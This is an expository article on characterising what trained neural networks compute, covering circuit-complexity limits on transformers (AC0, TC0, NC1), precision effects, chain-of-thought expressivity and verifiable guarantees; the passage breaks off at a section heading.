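# Methods for characterising what trained neural networks compute: complexity bounds, renormalisation and probing

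## What it means to say what a trained network computes

A neural network is a mathematical function built from multiplications, additions and a fixed non-linear operation, repeated many times. The numbers that the network multiplies by and adds are its weights. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them step by step to lower a loss, which measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones on a set of examples. After training the weights stay fixed, and anyone who has them can run the network on any input. It is much harder to say what the function does across all the inputs it might receive. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) explain in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that this is because developers design the training process but not the capabilities it produces. Complexity theory, statistical physics and information theory each offer a way to describe such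 a function, and in a smaller body of work researchers try to prove things about one given network directly.

### From weights to a function

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1. It has one hidden layer of two units and a single output:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

y = h₁ − 2h₂

The rectified linear unit (ReLU) replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. The pair (h₁, h₂) is the network's activation at the hidden layer, the vector of values the layer produces for a given input. The input (1, 0) gives the activation (1, 0) and the output 1, while the input (1, 1) gives the activation (2, 1) and the output 0. Across all four inputs, the output is 1 exactly when the two bits differ.

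If the −2 in the last line is changed to −1, the output on (1, 1) becomes 1, and the network computes "at least one bit is 1" instead. The two networks give the same output on the other three inputs, so someone who tested only those three could not tell them apart.

Running a network on an input shows what it outputs there, but running it on every possible input quickly becomes infeasible as inputs get longer. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. There are about 16.8 million such inputs, and checking a network on all of them took roughly 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations. They chose sequences of four because that was the longest they could feasibly check, since each further number multiplies the number of inputs by 64. A language model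 with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words and word fragments) has about 10⁴⁷ possible prompts of only ten tokens.

A first obstacle to reading the function off the weights is that many different sets of weights give the same function. For example, swapping two hidden units along with their connections doesn't change the output. *Local Observability and Moving Horizon Estimation-based Training of Feedforward Neural Networks* (2026) gives a less obvious example, a network with one input that adds up the outputs of three hidden ReLU units. If two of the hidden weights are positive and the third is negative, only the sum of the positive pair affects the output, so no input-output data could distinguish a pair of 1 and 3 from a pair of 2 and 2. A description of the function therefore has to ignore even large differences in the weights if they don't affect the output, but reflect those that do,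 such as a change in the negative weight from −2 to −1.

*AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny trained networks that the Alignment Research Center released in January 2026, shows how hard this is in practice. Some of these networks take in a sequence one number at a time and output the position of the second-largest. For the smallest, with 10 parameters and sequences of two numbers, the researchers worked out every region of the input plane on which the network is linear. They derived an error rate of about 1 in 13,000 from the weights alone, very close to the measured rate. For a network with 432 parameters, which handles sequences of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy, they identified what 5 of the 16 hidden units approximately compute and built a larger network by hand that does the task better. But they could not turn this into an estimate of the trained network's accuracy that was competitive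 with running it on random samples.

A language model can learn a limited amount about what a network computes by reading its weights. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) reports an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude was given prompts containing the weights of four networks, each trained to play a different Atari game, and was asked which game each network had learned. Claude named Pong and Freeway in all five attempts, Breakout in four of five, and the fourth game in none. The paper attributes part of this success to recall, because the weights show which bytes of the console's memory matter to the network, but connecting those bytes with a game takes prior knowledge. Naming the game also requires much less understanding than predicting the network's move in a given position. Sharkey and colleagues set a more demanding standard for understanding, which includes using knowledge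 of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour even on arbitrary inputs.

### The transformer in outline

Most of the networks studied with these methods are transformers, the architecture behind essentially all current large language models. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026), a survey, gives the standard formal definition. The input is a string of n tokens. The network turns each token into a vector of d numbers by adding a vector for the token to a vector for its position in the string. A fixed number of layers then transform these n vectors, each in two steps.

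*Attention* moves information between positions. The layer multiplies the vector at each position by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The score of position j for position i is the dot product of i's query and j's key, divided by a constant. The softmax function exponentiates each of position i's scores and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, which gives positive weights that add up to 1. The layer averages the value vectors using these weights, multiplies the result by another matrix and adds it to the vector at position i. If all scores are equal, the weighted average is a plain average, so the bits 1, 0, 1, 1 give 3/4. A layer usually runs several of these computations, called attention heads, in parallel. In models that generate text, a position can receive information only from itself and earlier positions.

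The *feed-forward* step applies, separately to each position, a small network of the kind shown above, with one hidden layer of ReLU units. It again adds its output to the existing vector.

After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final position into a yes-or-no answer or a choice of next token. Two features of this design matter for theory. The number of layers does not depend on the input's length, and the machine stores each value in a limited number of bits.

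### Entropy, cross-entropy and code length

Information theory measures uncertainty by the length of a message in bits. An ideal code assigns a codeword of −log₂ p bits to an outcome with probability p, so more likely outcomes get shorter codewords.

Suppose someone tosses two fair coins and reports the number of heads. The report is "one" with probability 1/2 and "none" or "two" with probability 1/4 each. The ideal lengths are 1, 2 and 2 bits, which the codewords 0, 10 and 11 achieve. The average length is ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 2 = 1.5 bits. This average is the *entropy* of the report, H(p) = −Σ p log₂ p. No code that lets the receiver recover every report has a shorter average length.

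A person who wrongly believes that "none" has probability 1/2 and the other two reports 1/4 each would give the short codeword to "none". The average length is then ¼ × 1 + ½ × 2 + ¼ × 2 = 1.75 bits. This is the *cross-entropy* of the true distribution p with the believed distribution q, H(p, q) = −Σ p log₂ q. It is never smaller than the entropy, and the excess, here a quarter of a bit, measures how wrong the beliefs are. (Where −log₂ p is not a whole number, codes that pack a long message into one block come within a bit or two of the ideal total.)

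Most language models use the same formula as their loss, usually with natural logarithms instead of base 2. A model's loss on a text is therefore, up to a constant factor, the number of bits needed to send the text using a code built from the model's predictions. Any predictor that outputs probabilities has a code length in this sense, including a small predictor trained on another network's activations.

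### Four objects of description

Statements about "what a network computes" can be about quite different things, and much confusion comes from moving between them without noticing.

An *architecture class* is the set of all functions that networks of one design can compute, whatever their weights. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) formally defines it as a family of networks with the same structure and different weights. In a typical result, Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026) prove in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* that no one-layer transformer can tell, for strings of every length, whether the number of ones is odd, but that a two-layer transformer with suitable weights can. The one-layer result applies to every trained one-layer transformer that fits the formal model, while the two-layer result leaves open whether training would find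 the weights. Kolaitis and Sengupta call linking such results to the behaviour of real trained models a central challenge for the field.

An *ensemble* is a collection of networks that differ only in their random initial weights or in the noise of training, and claims about an ensemble concern its typical members. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) reports that, for long enough inputs, a randomly initialised transformer will almost surely have many strings on which flipping any single bit leaves its output unchanged. No such strings exist for the task of deciding whether a string has an odd or even number of 1s, and the paper concludes that transformers cannot learn this task for long inputs. This is consistent with the two-layer construction, because the weights that solve the task exist but are so unusual that a random draw will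 practically never produce them. A fact about typical networks may likewise be false of a particular deployed network.

A description can also concern *one network's activations*. In the two-bit network above, the hidden activation h₁ equals the number of ones in the input. The output does not determine this count, because zero ones and two ones both give 0. Activations can hold information that never reaches the output, so drawing conclusions about behaviour from them requires further argument. In their review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, Bereska and Gavves (2024) draw a related distinction between concept-based methods, which look for chosen concepts in a network's internal representations, and behavioural methods, which treat the network as a black box.

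The last object is *one network's input-output behaviour*, which is usually what people care about when deciding whether to use a system. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) gives the example "The system must never enter an unsafe state". This is a worst-case requirement on behaviour, because it must hold for every input in a stated set. Accuracy is an average over inputs, so it can be high even when the worst case is bad.

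### When a guarantee is usable

A guarantee is a proven statement about a network's behaviour, together with its conditions and the inputs it covers. Many theorems that fit this definition do not help anyone assess a network. Four tests separate the useful ones from the rest.

A guarantee about a trained network has to apply to the network itself. In *Bound to Disagree*, Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026) find that many bounds on a network's error rate on fresh data apply only to a modified version of the network, such as a compressed copy. They instead bound the error rate of a simpler stand-in, then use extra unlabelled data to bound how often the stand-in and the original disagree. If the stand-in is wrong on at most 3% of inputs and the two disagree on at most 2%, the original is wrong on at most 5%.

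The conditions of a guarantee must be checkable. The 5% above holds with high probability, and only if the test data and future inputs come from the same source, which a user may not be able to confirm. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (2025) finds that guarantees for cyber-physical systems (machines under software control, such as robots and vehicles) rarely come with stated assumptions about the neural network. When such a guarantee fails, it is unclear whether the network caused the failure.

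A bound is useful only if it is tight enough for the decision at hand. For example, a 5% upper bound on the error rate is enough for a buyer who can tolerate 10%, but not for one who needs 1%. Theorists call a bound vacuous if it rules nothing out, as in "the error rate is at most 100%". Bazinet and colleagues report that most bounds are vacuous for medium-sized and large networks.

Finally, the computation has to be feasible. This test is in tension with the previous one, as the results of Gross and colleagues show. They checked every possible input to 151 trained networks, which gave the exact accuracy, 99.92% on average. A proof that exploits the network's structure needs about four million times fewer operations and guarantees 95.3%. Another proof needs a sixteenth as many operations as that one, but guarantees only 70.2%. The networks are equally accurate in all three cases, and the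 guarantees are lower because the proofs are shorter.

### Parity on four bits

Parity is the task of determining whether a string of bits has an odd number of ones. The answer is 1 for eight of the sixteen four-bit strings. For example, 1011 has three ones and gives 1, while 1001 has two and gives 0. Flipping any single bit changes the answer. If the bits are fair coin tosses, the answer has one bit of entropy, and knowing three of the four bits does not reduce it.

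A small network can nevertheless compute it. With s for the number of ones, the formula

y = ReLU(s) − 2 ReLU(s − 1) + 2 ReLU(s − 2) − 2 ReLU(s − 3)

gives 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 as s runs from 0 to 4. Add a fifth input with the same weights and the network is right on 31 of the 32 strings. On 11111 it outputs −1 where the answer is 1. An average over random five-bit strings would show an accuracy of almost 97%, and a test on thirty of them could easily miss the failure.

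Applying the three methods to parity shows how they differ. Circuit complexity compares an architecture with circuits of logic gates and yields limits that hold for all weights, such as how many layers are needed to compute parity as strings grow longer. Renormalisation, a technique from physics, repeatedly averages out detail and tracks which quantities still matter. It suits parity poorly because parity depends on every bit. Information-theoretic probing trains small predictors on a network's activations and measures in bits how much of a chosen property they can recover, so it can find the layer at which the input's parity becomes readable. The standard of comparison for all three is a direct proof about one network's behaviour. Running the four-bit network on all sixteen strings provides such a proof and takes very little computation.

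## Circuit limits on a transformer that answers in one pass

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so a longer prompt adds computations for different positions that can run in parallel within each layer, but it doesn't add sequential steps. Boolean circuits of limited depth work the same way, so theorists use them to derive limits on transformers.

A Boolean circuit is a network of logic gates without loops. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one input is 1, and a NOT gate flips its single input. A gate's *fan-in* is its number of inputs. A circuit's *size* is its number of gates, and its *depth* is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output. Depth corresponds to time on a parallel machine, because gates that don't depend on each other can run at the same time.

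Each circuit takes inputs of only one length, so theorists use a *circuit family*, with one circuit for each length n, and study how the circuits' size and depth grow with n.

### Circuits for parity

The most direct circuit for parity has one AND gate for each string whose answer is 1. NOT gates invert the bits that are 0 in that string, and an OR gate combines the outputs of the AND gates. For four bits, this takes eight AND gates. The depth is 3 for any number of bits n, but the number of AND gates is 2ⁿ⁻¹, or about 6 × 10²⁹ for 100 bits.

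A different circuit needs few gates but more depth. The parity of two bits is (x₁ OR x₂) AND NOT (x₁ AND x₂). A circuit can compute this for each pair of bits, then for each pair of results, until one bit remains. Four bits take two rounds and n bits take about log₂ n rounds, so the depth grows slowly with the length of the input.

Gates that count avoid both costs. Let Tₖ be a threshold gate that outputs 1 if at least k of its inputs are 1, and connect all four bits to each of T₁, T₂, T₃ and T₄. Then

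parity = (T₁ AND NOT T₂) OR (T₃ AND NOT T₄)

The first bracket is 1 if exactly one bit is 1, and the second if exactly three are. On 1011, the gates T₁, T₂ and T₃ output 1 and T₄ outputs 0, so the second bracket gives the correct answer, 1. This circuit has nine gates and depth 4. For any even number of bits n, the same design has 2n + 1 gates and the same depth. Majority gates can compute all the thresholds. A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1, and adding constant inputs shifts its threshold. For example, four bits together with three constant ones have a majority of ones exactly when at least one of the four bits is 1.

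### AC⁰, TC⁰ and NC¹

The three circuits for parity correspond to three ways of limiting a circuit family. All the classes below require polynomial size, meaning at most nᶜ + c gates for some constant c.

- AC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of constant depth can solve with NOT gates and with AND and OR gates of any fan-in.
- TC⁰ is the same, but also allows majority gates of any fan-in.
- NC¹ allows AND and OR gates with at most two inputs each, but lets the depth grow in proportion to log n.

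Every problem in AC⁰ is also in TC⁰, and every problem in TC⁰ is also in NC¹. The threshold circuit above computes parity, so parity is in TC⁰. Furst, Saxe and Sipser proved in 1984 that parity is not in AC⁰, so TC⁰ is strictly larger than AC⁰. Their method, random restriction, fixes most of the input bits to random values. An AND gate with many inputs then almost certainly receives a 0 and becomes constant, and an OR gate with many inputs almost certainly receives a 1 and does the same. The layers of a small, shallow circuit therefore collapse one after another until its output depends on very few of the bits that are still free, whereas parity depends on all of them. Nobody has proved that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, though most complexity theorists believe they do.

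Nothing so far requires the circuits in a family to be related, which affects what limits like these mean. *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?*, a survey by Strobl, Merrill and colleagues (2023), gives an example that works for any set of whole numbers, including one that no computer program can decide. If n is in the set, the circuit for inputs of length n outputs 1 on the string of n ones. For every other n, the circuit always outputs 0. These circuits are tiny, yet when the set is undecidable, the family solves an undecidable problem.

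A *uniform* family rules this out, because a program with limited memory or time must describe the circuit for length n. Under L-uniformity, the program may use memory proportional to log n. DLOGTIME-uniformity is stricter and requires the program to check individual gates and connections in time proportional to log n.

### Softmax, average and hard attention

Proofs about transformers use several versions of attention. Softmax attention, the version in real models, gives some weight to every position. *Average hard attention* divides the weight equally among the positions with the highest score and gives nothing to the others. Softmax attention approaches it as the differences between scores grow. *Unique hard attention* puts all the weight on a single position with the highest score, usually the leftmost. (Authors have used "hard attention" for both of these, which makes some results look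 contradictory.)

The type of attention matters for counting. Suppose all scores are equal and the values are the bits 1, 0, 1, 1. Softmax and average hard attention both return 3/4, from which a feed-forward step can recover the count of three and then the parity. Unique hard attention returns the first bit, 1, and would return the same for 1, 0, 0, 1, so its output doesn't determine the count.

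### Turning layers into circuits

To prove that transformers of some kind compute only functions in AC⁰ or TC⁰, theorists build a circuit that does the same computation. Ehrmuth and Strieker (2026) describe the construction in general terms in *Average Attention Transformers and Arithmetic Circuits*. Once the input length n is fixed, the vectors that encode the positions are constants, so they can be part of the circuit. Each attention score depends on two vectors, and a small circuit computes it for each pair of positions. The n² copies of this circuit make the whole circuit large but not deep, because they run in parallel. The feed-forward step needs another n small circuits. Pooling, which combines the values from all positions, is the only step that takes n vectors at once.

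The small circuits exist because each vector needs few bits. A vector of 3 log₂ n bits has n³ possible values. A circuit can use one AND gate to recognise each value and combine the results with OR gates. The same method took 2ⁿ⁻¹ gates for parity, but here it needs only polynomially many, so a small circuit can compute any function of the vector.

Stacking the circuits for the L layers of a transformer then gives a circuit whose depth is at most L times a constant, and L does not change with n. Whether the result is in AC⁰ or TC⁰ depends on the pooling step.

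Hao, Angluin and Frank (2022), in *Formal Language Recognition by Hard Attention Transformers*, proved that unique hard attention stays within AC⁰. The circuit finds the position that attention selects by comparing scores in pairs. Attention selects position j if j's score is higher than every earlier score and at least as high as every later one, and a single AND gate can combine the results of these comparisons.

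Their theorem allows activations to be any mathematical objects, with no limit on precision, because few different activations can occur. With one attention head, the activation at a position after one layer depends only on the token there, one other token, and the positions of both. After two layers, it depends on at most four tokens and their positions. The number of possible activations is polynomial in n, so the circuit can replace each one with a label whose length is proportional to log n.

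A transformer with unique hard attention therefore cannot compute parity for all lengths, whatever its weights. Hahn had proved this in 2020 by adapting random restriction to attention, and the circuit proof extends the result to every problem outside AC⁰, including majority. AC⁰ still contains problems that relate distant parts of a string, such as recognising palindromes. Hao and colleagues construct a transformer with two layers and one head that solves this problem. The first layer compares each symbol with the one at the mirror-image position, and the second layer detects any mismatch.

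Averaging requires majority gates. The average of n bits exceeds 1/2 exactly when most of them are 1, so a circuit that could average could also solve majority, which is outside AC⁰. A circuit with threshold gates can count the ones and write the total in binary, and the last digit is the parity. *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC⁰* (Chiang, 2024) also covers the other operations. Adding n numbers requires majority gates, but adding two numbers, comparing them or finding the largest of n numbers does not. TC⁰ circuits can also multiply n numbers or divide one number by another.

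### The log-precision theorem

A circuit that simulates softmax attention also has to do arithmetic at limited precision. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) assume that every intermediate value fits in O(log n) bits and that the feed-forward networks need only memory proportional to the size of their input. Under these conditions, they prove that a transformer can solve only problems in L-uniform TC⁰. The result covers classification and the choice of a single next token, but not a model that reads its own output back in.

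A number of bits proportional to log n is a natural choice because it is enough to store a position in the input and is roughly what counting needs. If s of the n input bits are 1, the average of all n bits is s/n, and changing a 0 to a 1 raises it by 1/n. For an input of 1,024 bits, telling neighbouring counts apart takes about ten binary digits.

### The same limit as a logical formula

A circuit family is an awkward description of a transformer because it consists of infinitely many circuits, one for each input length. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) prove in *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* that a single logical formula can describe the transformer on inputs of every length. The formula is written in first-order logic with majority quantifiers, which adds "for at least half of all positions i" (Mi) to the usual "there is a position i" (∃i) and "for all positions i" (∀i).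 It can compare positions in the string, read the binary digits of a position's number and check which token is at a given position.

For example, ∃i [a(i) ∧ b(i+1)] is true if the string contains an "a" immediately followed by a "b". The following formula is true for strings such as "aaabbb", which have some number of a's followed by the same number of b's:

Mi a(i) ∧ Mj b(j) ∧ ¬∃k, ℓ [a(k) ∧ b(ℓ) ∧ ℓ < k]

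The first two parts require at least half of the tokens to be a's and at least half to be b's, so there must be equally many of each. The last part forbids a "b" before an "a". Majority quantifiers can also express "exactly k positions" (∃ᵏ), which makes parity easy to write. The parity formula is true when exactly k positions hold a 1, for some number k whose last binary digit is 1.

The problems this logic can express are exactly those in DLOGTIME-uniform TC⁰, so the theorem also strengthens the earlier L-uniform bound. Integer division is among the hardest problems in this class, meaning that the others reduce to it. So for any such transformer and any input, simple formulas define two whole numbers whose quotient has the transformer's answer as one of its binary digits.

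Merrill and Sabharwal suggest that people might understand trained models by translating them into this logic, because each part of a formula is a condition on the input, while a transformer's internal modules work on vectors with no obvious meaning. The theorem guarantees that a formula exists but not that it is short, and a formula that encodes billions of weights might be no easier to read than the weights.

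### Which limits are exact

These theorems are upper bounds, so they show that transformers cannot solve problems outside a class, but not that they can solve every problem inside it. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that Barceló and colleagues proved that transformers with unique hard attention cannot solve some problems in AC⁰, the upper bound for these transformers. The same work shows that they can solve every problem expressible in first-order logic with arbitrary properties of single positions, which is a large part of AC⁰.

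Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that constant-precision transformers capture all of AC⁰, and logarithmic-precision transformers all of TC⁰, if the length d of each vector can grow polynomially with n. The bounds for these precisions are exact under that condition, but a trained network has a fixed d, so the result describes a sequence of ever larger networks. Merrill and Sabharwal believe that many formulas in their logic have no equivalent transformer, and they leave an exact description as an open problem.

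Another way to prove a lower bound is to put the circuit in the prompt. Merrill and Sabharwal construct a transformer that reads a description of a TC⁰ circuit along with an input and computes the circuit's output. The weights then don't need to contain the algorithm, but someone has to supply a circuit for each input length.

Real models use softmax attention, but many constructions of transformers that solve a given problem use hard attention. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) explains that converting such a construction to softmax requires keeping the softmax and rounding errors small enough that the model still outputs the same tokens. Proofs of upper bounds avoid this difficulty because they simulate a given transformer instead of constructing one.

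### What lies out of reach, and on what condition

A person can easily evaluate a Boolean formula without variables, such as (0 ∧ ¬1) ∨ (¬0 ∧ 1), which is true, by working from the innermost brackets outwards. Chiang contrasts this task with checking that the brackets match, which transformers can do. Evaluation is *complete* for NC¹, meaning that every problem in NC¹ reduces to it. If TC⁰ circuits could evaluate formulas, they could solve every problem in NC¹, and the two classes would be the same. A log-precision transformer therefore cannot evaluate formulas of every length unless TC⁰ = NC¹.

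Most exclusions beyond TC⁰ have this form. In the table, L is the class of problems solvable with memory proportional to log n, and P is the class solvable in polynomial time.

| Problem | Out of reach for log-precision transformers if |
|---|---|
| Evaluating a Boolean formula without variables | TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ |
| Composing a sequence of rearrangements of five objects | TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ |
| Deciding whether a path connects two points in an undirected graph | NC¹ ≠ L |
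| Solving a system of linear equations | L ≠ P |
| Computing the permanent of a matrix | no condition |

None of the conditions in the first four rows has been proved. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that researchers have not even ruled out that TC⁰ equals P. A proof of equality would astonish complexity theorists, but until someone settles the question, these exclusions remain well-supported conjectures.

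The exception is the permanent of a square matrix, which is the sum of the products from every way of choosing one entry in each row with no two in the same column. For a two-by-two matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), it is ad + bc. Allender proved in 1999 that the permanent is outside DLOGTIME-uniform TC⁰, so under this stricter form of uniformity its exclusion doesn't depend on an unproven assumption.

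The second row shows that tasks beyond TC⁰ need not require much memory. Tracking five cups as they are swapped only requires remembering their current order, which is one of 120. A *finite automaton*, a machine with a fixed number of states that reads the input once from left to right, can do this. Parity needs just two states. Chiang uses a theorem of Barrington and colleagues to divide the tasks that finite automata can do into two kinds. Tasks of the first kind, like the cups, are complete for NC¹. Tasks of the second kind, like parity, can be solved by constant-depth circuits with extra gates that test whether a count is divisible by a fixed number. Transformers with average hard attention and suitable position vectors can do every task of the second kind but, unless TC⁰ = NC¹, none of the first.

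All the exclusions, including the unconditional one, apply only when there is no limit on input length. For any fixed maximum length, a large enough circuit can store the right answer to every input. Merrill and Sabharwal therefore warn that their results do not rule out a practical transformer solving hard problems on short inputs. The theorems do not give a length at which errors must begin.

They also propose a "parallelism tradeoff", the idea that any architecture as parallel as the transformer will have similar limits. They present this as speculation, but the simulation argument gives it some support because it uses little about attention itself. It relies mainly on the number of layers being constant and on shallow circuits being able to compute each layer's operations.

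### How much depends on precision

Computers store numbers in 16 or 32 bits regardless of the input's length, so real transformers have constant precision. Li and colleagues prove that such a transformer can solve only problems in AC⁰, assuming it rounds after every addition. This rounding can make a running total of ones stop increasing. With four significant binary digits, for example, 16 + 1 = 17 falls halfway between the representable numbers 16 and 18. Their rule rounds ties towards zero, so the total stays at 16 however many ones follow.

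Other theorists assume that the machine adds all n numbers exactly and rounds once at the end. If each 1 counts as +1 and each 0 as −1, rounding preserves the sign of the exact sum, which shows which bit is in the majority. AC⁰ circuits cannot determine this. Strobl and colleagues write that the effect of such rounding choices still needs a proper formal treatment.

Constant precision also brings softmax close to hard attention. In their paper on logic, Merrill and Sabharwal show that with p bits of precision, at most 2^(2^p) positions can receive nonzero weight, because weights too small to represent round to zero. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) cites a related result by Jerad and colleagues that limits on unique hard attention also apply to softmax transformers with fixed precision.

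Merrill and Sabharwal calculate that the cut-off for equal attention is 2²⁶ tokens, about 67 million, in the common 16-bit format float16, and more than 10⁴⁰ in bfloat16. An 8-bit format allows only about 2,048 tokens, which is shorter than many ordinary prompts. They conclude that log precision is the better model of transformers in use, even though it lets the number of bits grow. However, their figures concern the smallest weight that a format can store, and a sum can lose accuracy at much shorter lengths. Float16 keeps eleven significant binary digits, so a total that increases by one at a time stops growing at 2,048.

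Chiang proved that softmax transformers remain in TC⁰ even if the number of bits of precision grows polynomially with n, rather than logarithmically. For average hard attention with rational weights and no layer normalisation (a step that rescales vectors), he avoids rounding by storing each number as a fraction of two whole numbers. Adding n fractions requires a common denominator, which can make the numbers about n times longer, so after L layers their length grows like nᴸ. This is far too long for practical use but still polynomial, and TC⁰ circuits can do exact arithmetic on numbers of that length.

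Softmax is harder to analyse because its exponentials are generally irrational. Chiang approximates them and obtains the TC⁰ bound for exact softmax transformers whose output stays far enough from the boundary between yes and no. This distance, called the *margin*, may shrink as fast as 2 to the power of minus a polynomial in n. The theorem does not cover exact softmax transformers with even smaller margins, but so small a difference would be lost on a machine with polynomially many bits.

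Whether a softmax transformer can compute parity depends on whether a correct answer with a very small margin counts. Flipping one bit of an n-bit string changes an average over the string by only 1/n. Hahn showed that, if the rest of the network cannot amplify small differences without limit, a softmax transformer's predictions for parity cannot approach certainty on long strings. Chiang and Cholak later built a transformer that gives the right answer at every length, but its confidence approaches 50% as strings get longer. They also built a confident version, which relies on layer normalisation without the small constant that implementations add to avoid dividing by zero.

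Ehrmuth and Strieker use real numbers of unlimited precision instead of bits. Their circuits have gates that add any number of reals, multiply two reals or determine a real's sign. Transformers with average hard attention compute only functions that such circuits can compute with constant depth and polynomial size. This class is not directly comparable with TC⁰, because a single real number can hold unlimited information, but the circuit depth is still constant.

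Precision alone therefore does not explain why some earlier theorists found that transformers can simulate any computer program. Pérez and colleagues, for example, assumed unlimited precision and average hard attention, but also let the model take as many intermediate steps as it needed before answering. Chiang's result for exact average attention in a single pass suggests that the extra power comes from those steps.

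## How written reasoning, extra depth and padding change the limits

The limits on a transformer that answers in one pass depend on its number of layers staying constant as the input grows. A language model can compute beyond this fixed depth, with no change to its weights, by writing intermediate text (a *chain of thought*) before it answers. Each token it writes becomes part of its input, so its computation can continue for as long as it keeps writing.

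### How writing adds serial steps

Within one pass, a transformer cannot send a result from its last layer back to its first. Writing a token can carry a result back, because the token comes out of the last layer and enters the first layer at the next position. If a transformer with L layers writes T tokens before its answer, the longest chain of dependent operations passes through about L(T + 1) layers.

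A model can find the parity of 1011, for example, by writing the running parity after each bit: 1, 1, 0, 1. Each token depends only on the previous token and one bit of the input, and the last token is the answer. A log-precision transformer can also compute parity in one pass, but it cannot track the order of five cups through a series of swaps in one pass unless TC⁰ = NC¹. It can track them by writing the current order after each swap.

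Li and colleagues tested the idea by training transformers on four tasks with and without a chain of thought. One task, adding numbers modulo a fixed number, is easy to do in parallel, and a single layer was enough for parity, which is addition modulo 2. This doesn't contradict the proof that one layer cannot compute parity at every length, since an experiment covers only some lengths. The other three tasks were composing permutations, repeated squaring and evaluating Boolean circuits, which theorists believe are inherently serial. On these three tasks, models without a chain of thought needed many layers or failed altogether, while models that used a chain of thought succeeded once the number of layers passed a small threshold.

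### From logarithmic to unlimited steps

How much a transformer gains from written reasoning depends on how the number of tokens it writes grows with the input length n. The table combines results collected in Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey.

| Written tokens | Problems the transformer can solve | Precision | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| proportional to log n | only problems in AC⁰ | constant | softmax |
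| proportional to log n | only problems in TC⁰ | logarithmic | softmax |
| proportional to n | only problems solvable in time n², up to logarithmic factors | logarithmic | average hard |
| polynomial in n | exactly the problems in P | logarithmic | average hard |
| unlimited | anything a Turing machine can compute | unlimited | average hard |
| unlimited | anything a Turing machine can compute | logarithmic | softmax |

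The first two rows are the same classes as for a transformer that writes nothing, because a circuit can check every short text the model might write. With a vocabulary of two tokens, there are only n² different texts of 2 log₂ n tokens. For each text, the circuit checks whether every token is the one the model would have written after the tokens before it. Only one text passes, and the circuit outputs the answer that follows it. The checks run in parallel, so the depth stays constant. The method fails for texts of n tokens, because there are 2ⁿ of them.

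The next two rows come from *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023). Its upper bounds follow from the time and memory an ordinary computer needs to run the model. If the model reads n tokens and writes t, the computer performs n + t passes, each covering at most n + t earlier positions, for a total of about (n + t)² operations on short numbers. The computer also needs little memory, because after each token it can discard everything except the text. If t grows linearly with n, the model is therefore limited to roughly quadratic time and linear memory.

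Merrill and Sabharwal conclude that a transformer with linearly many steps still cannot recognise all context-free languages, which describe nested structures such as the syntax of programming languages, unless a faster recognition algorithm exists. The fastest known general algorithm takes as long as multiplying two n-by-n matrices, which is more than quadratic with current methods.

With polynomially many tokens, the upper bound becomes P, and the transformer can provably solve every problem in P. For example, it can solve systems of linear equations of any size, which a one-pass transformer cannot do unless complexity classes believed to be different are equal. The upper bounds hold for log-precision transformers in general, but the proof that the transformer can solve every problem in P assumes average hard attention, masking that limits attention to strictly earlier positions, and a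 slightly generalised form of layer normalisation.

Li and colleagues reach a similar result with softmax attention and constant precision. They let the length of each vector grow with log n and show that T written tokens are enough to simulate any circuit with T gates. Their weights may differ for each input length, whereas Merrill and Sabharwal use a single set of weights for all lengths. With polynomially many tokens, the transformers of Li and colleagues can therefore solve every problem that has polynomial-size circuits, including some undecidable ones.

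### A Turing machine written as text

A Turing machine is the standard model of a computer program. It has a finite set of internal states and a head that moves along a tape divided into cells. At each step it reads the symbol under the head, writes a new symbol, moves the head and changes state, following a fixed table of rules. The tape can grow without limit, so a transformer cannot store it in an activation.

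Merrill and Sabharwal have the model write a log of changes instead. Each token records the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction in which it moved. To produce the next token, the transformer works out what is under the head from the log:

1. It adds up the past moves to find the head's current position.
2. It finds the most recent step at which the head was at that position.
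3. It reads the symbol that the machine wrote there.

Suppose the head starts at cell 0 and moves right twice, then left. It wrote on cells 0, 1 and 2 in turn and is now at cell 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. It was last there at the second step, so the current symbol is the one it wrote then. If the head had not visited this cell before, the symbol would come from the original input or be blank. A feed-forward network then applies the table of rules.

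The second step is the hardest, because attention computes averages. At position i, the sum of the moves, which is the head position h, appears as h/i, so the same head position gives different values at different points in the text. To remove the denominator, Merrill and Sabharwal form the vector (h/i, 1/i, −h/i, −1/i) and scale it to length 1. The result depends only on h. The dot product of two such vectors is 1 if the head positions are equal and smaller otherwise, so attention can find the matching steps.

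The dot product is about 0.99 for positions 2 and 3, but for positions 1,000 and 1,001 it is only about 5 × 10⁻¹³ below 1, a difference too small for 32-bit arithmetic to register. Average hard attention picks the highest score however small the margin, and logarithmic precision provides more bits as the text gets longer, but a real model has neither. Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a 2026 proof by Jiang and colleagues that softmax attention with logarithmic precision can also simulate any Turing machine, which removes the dependence on hard attention but not on growing precision.

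### Depth that grows with the input

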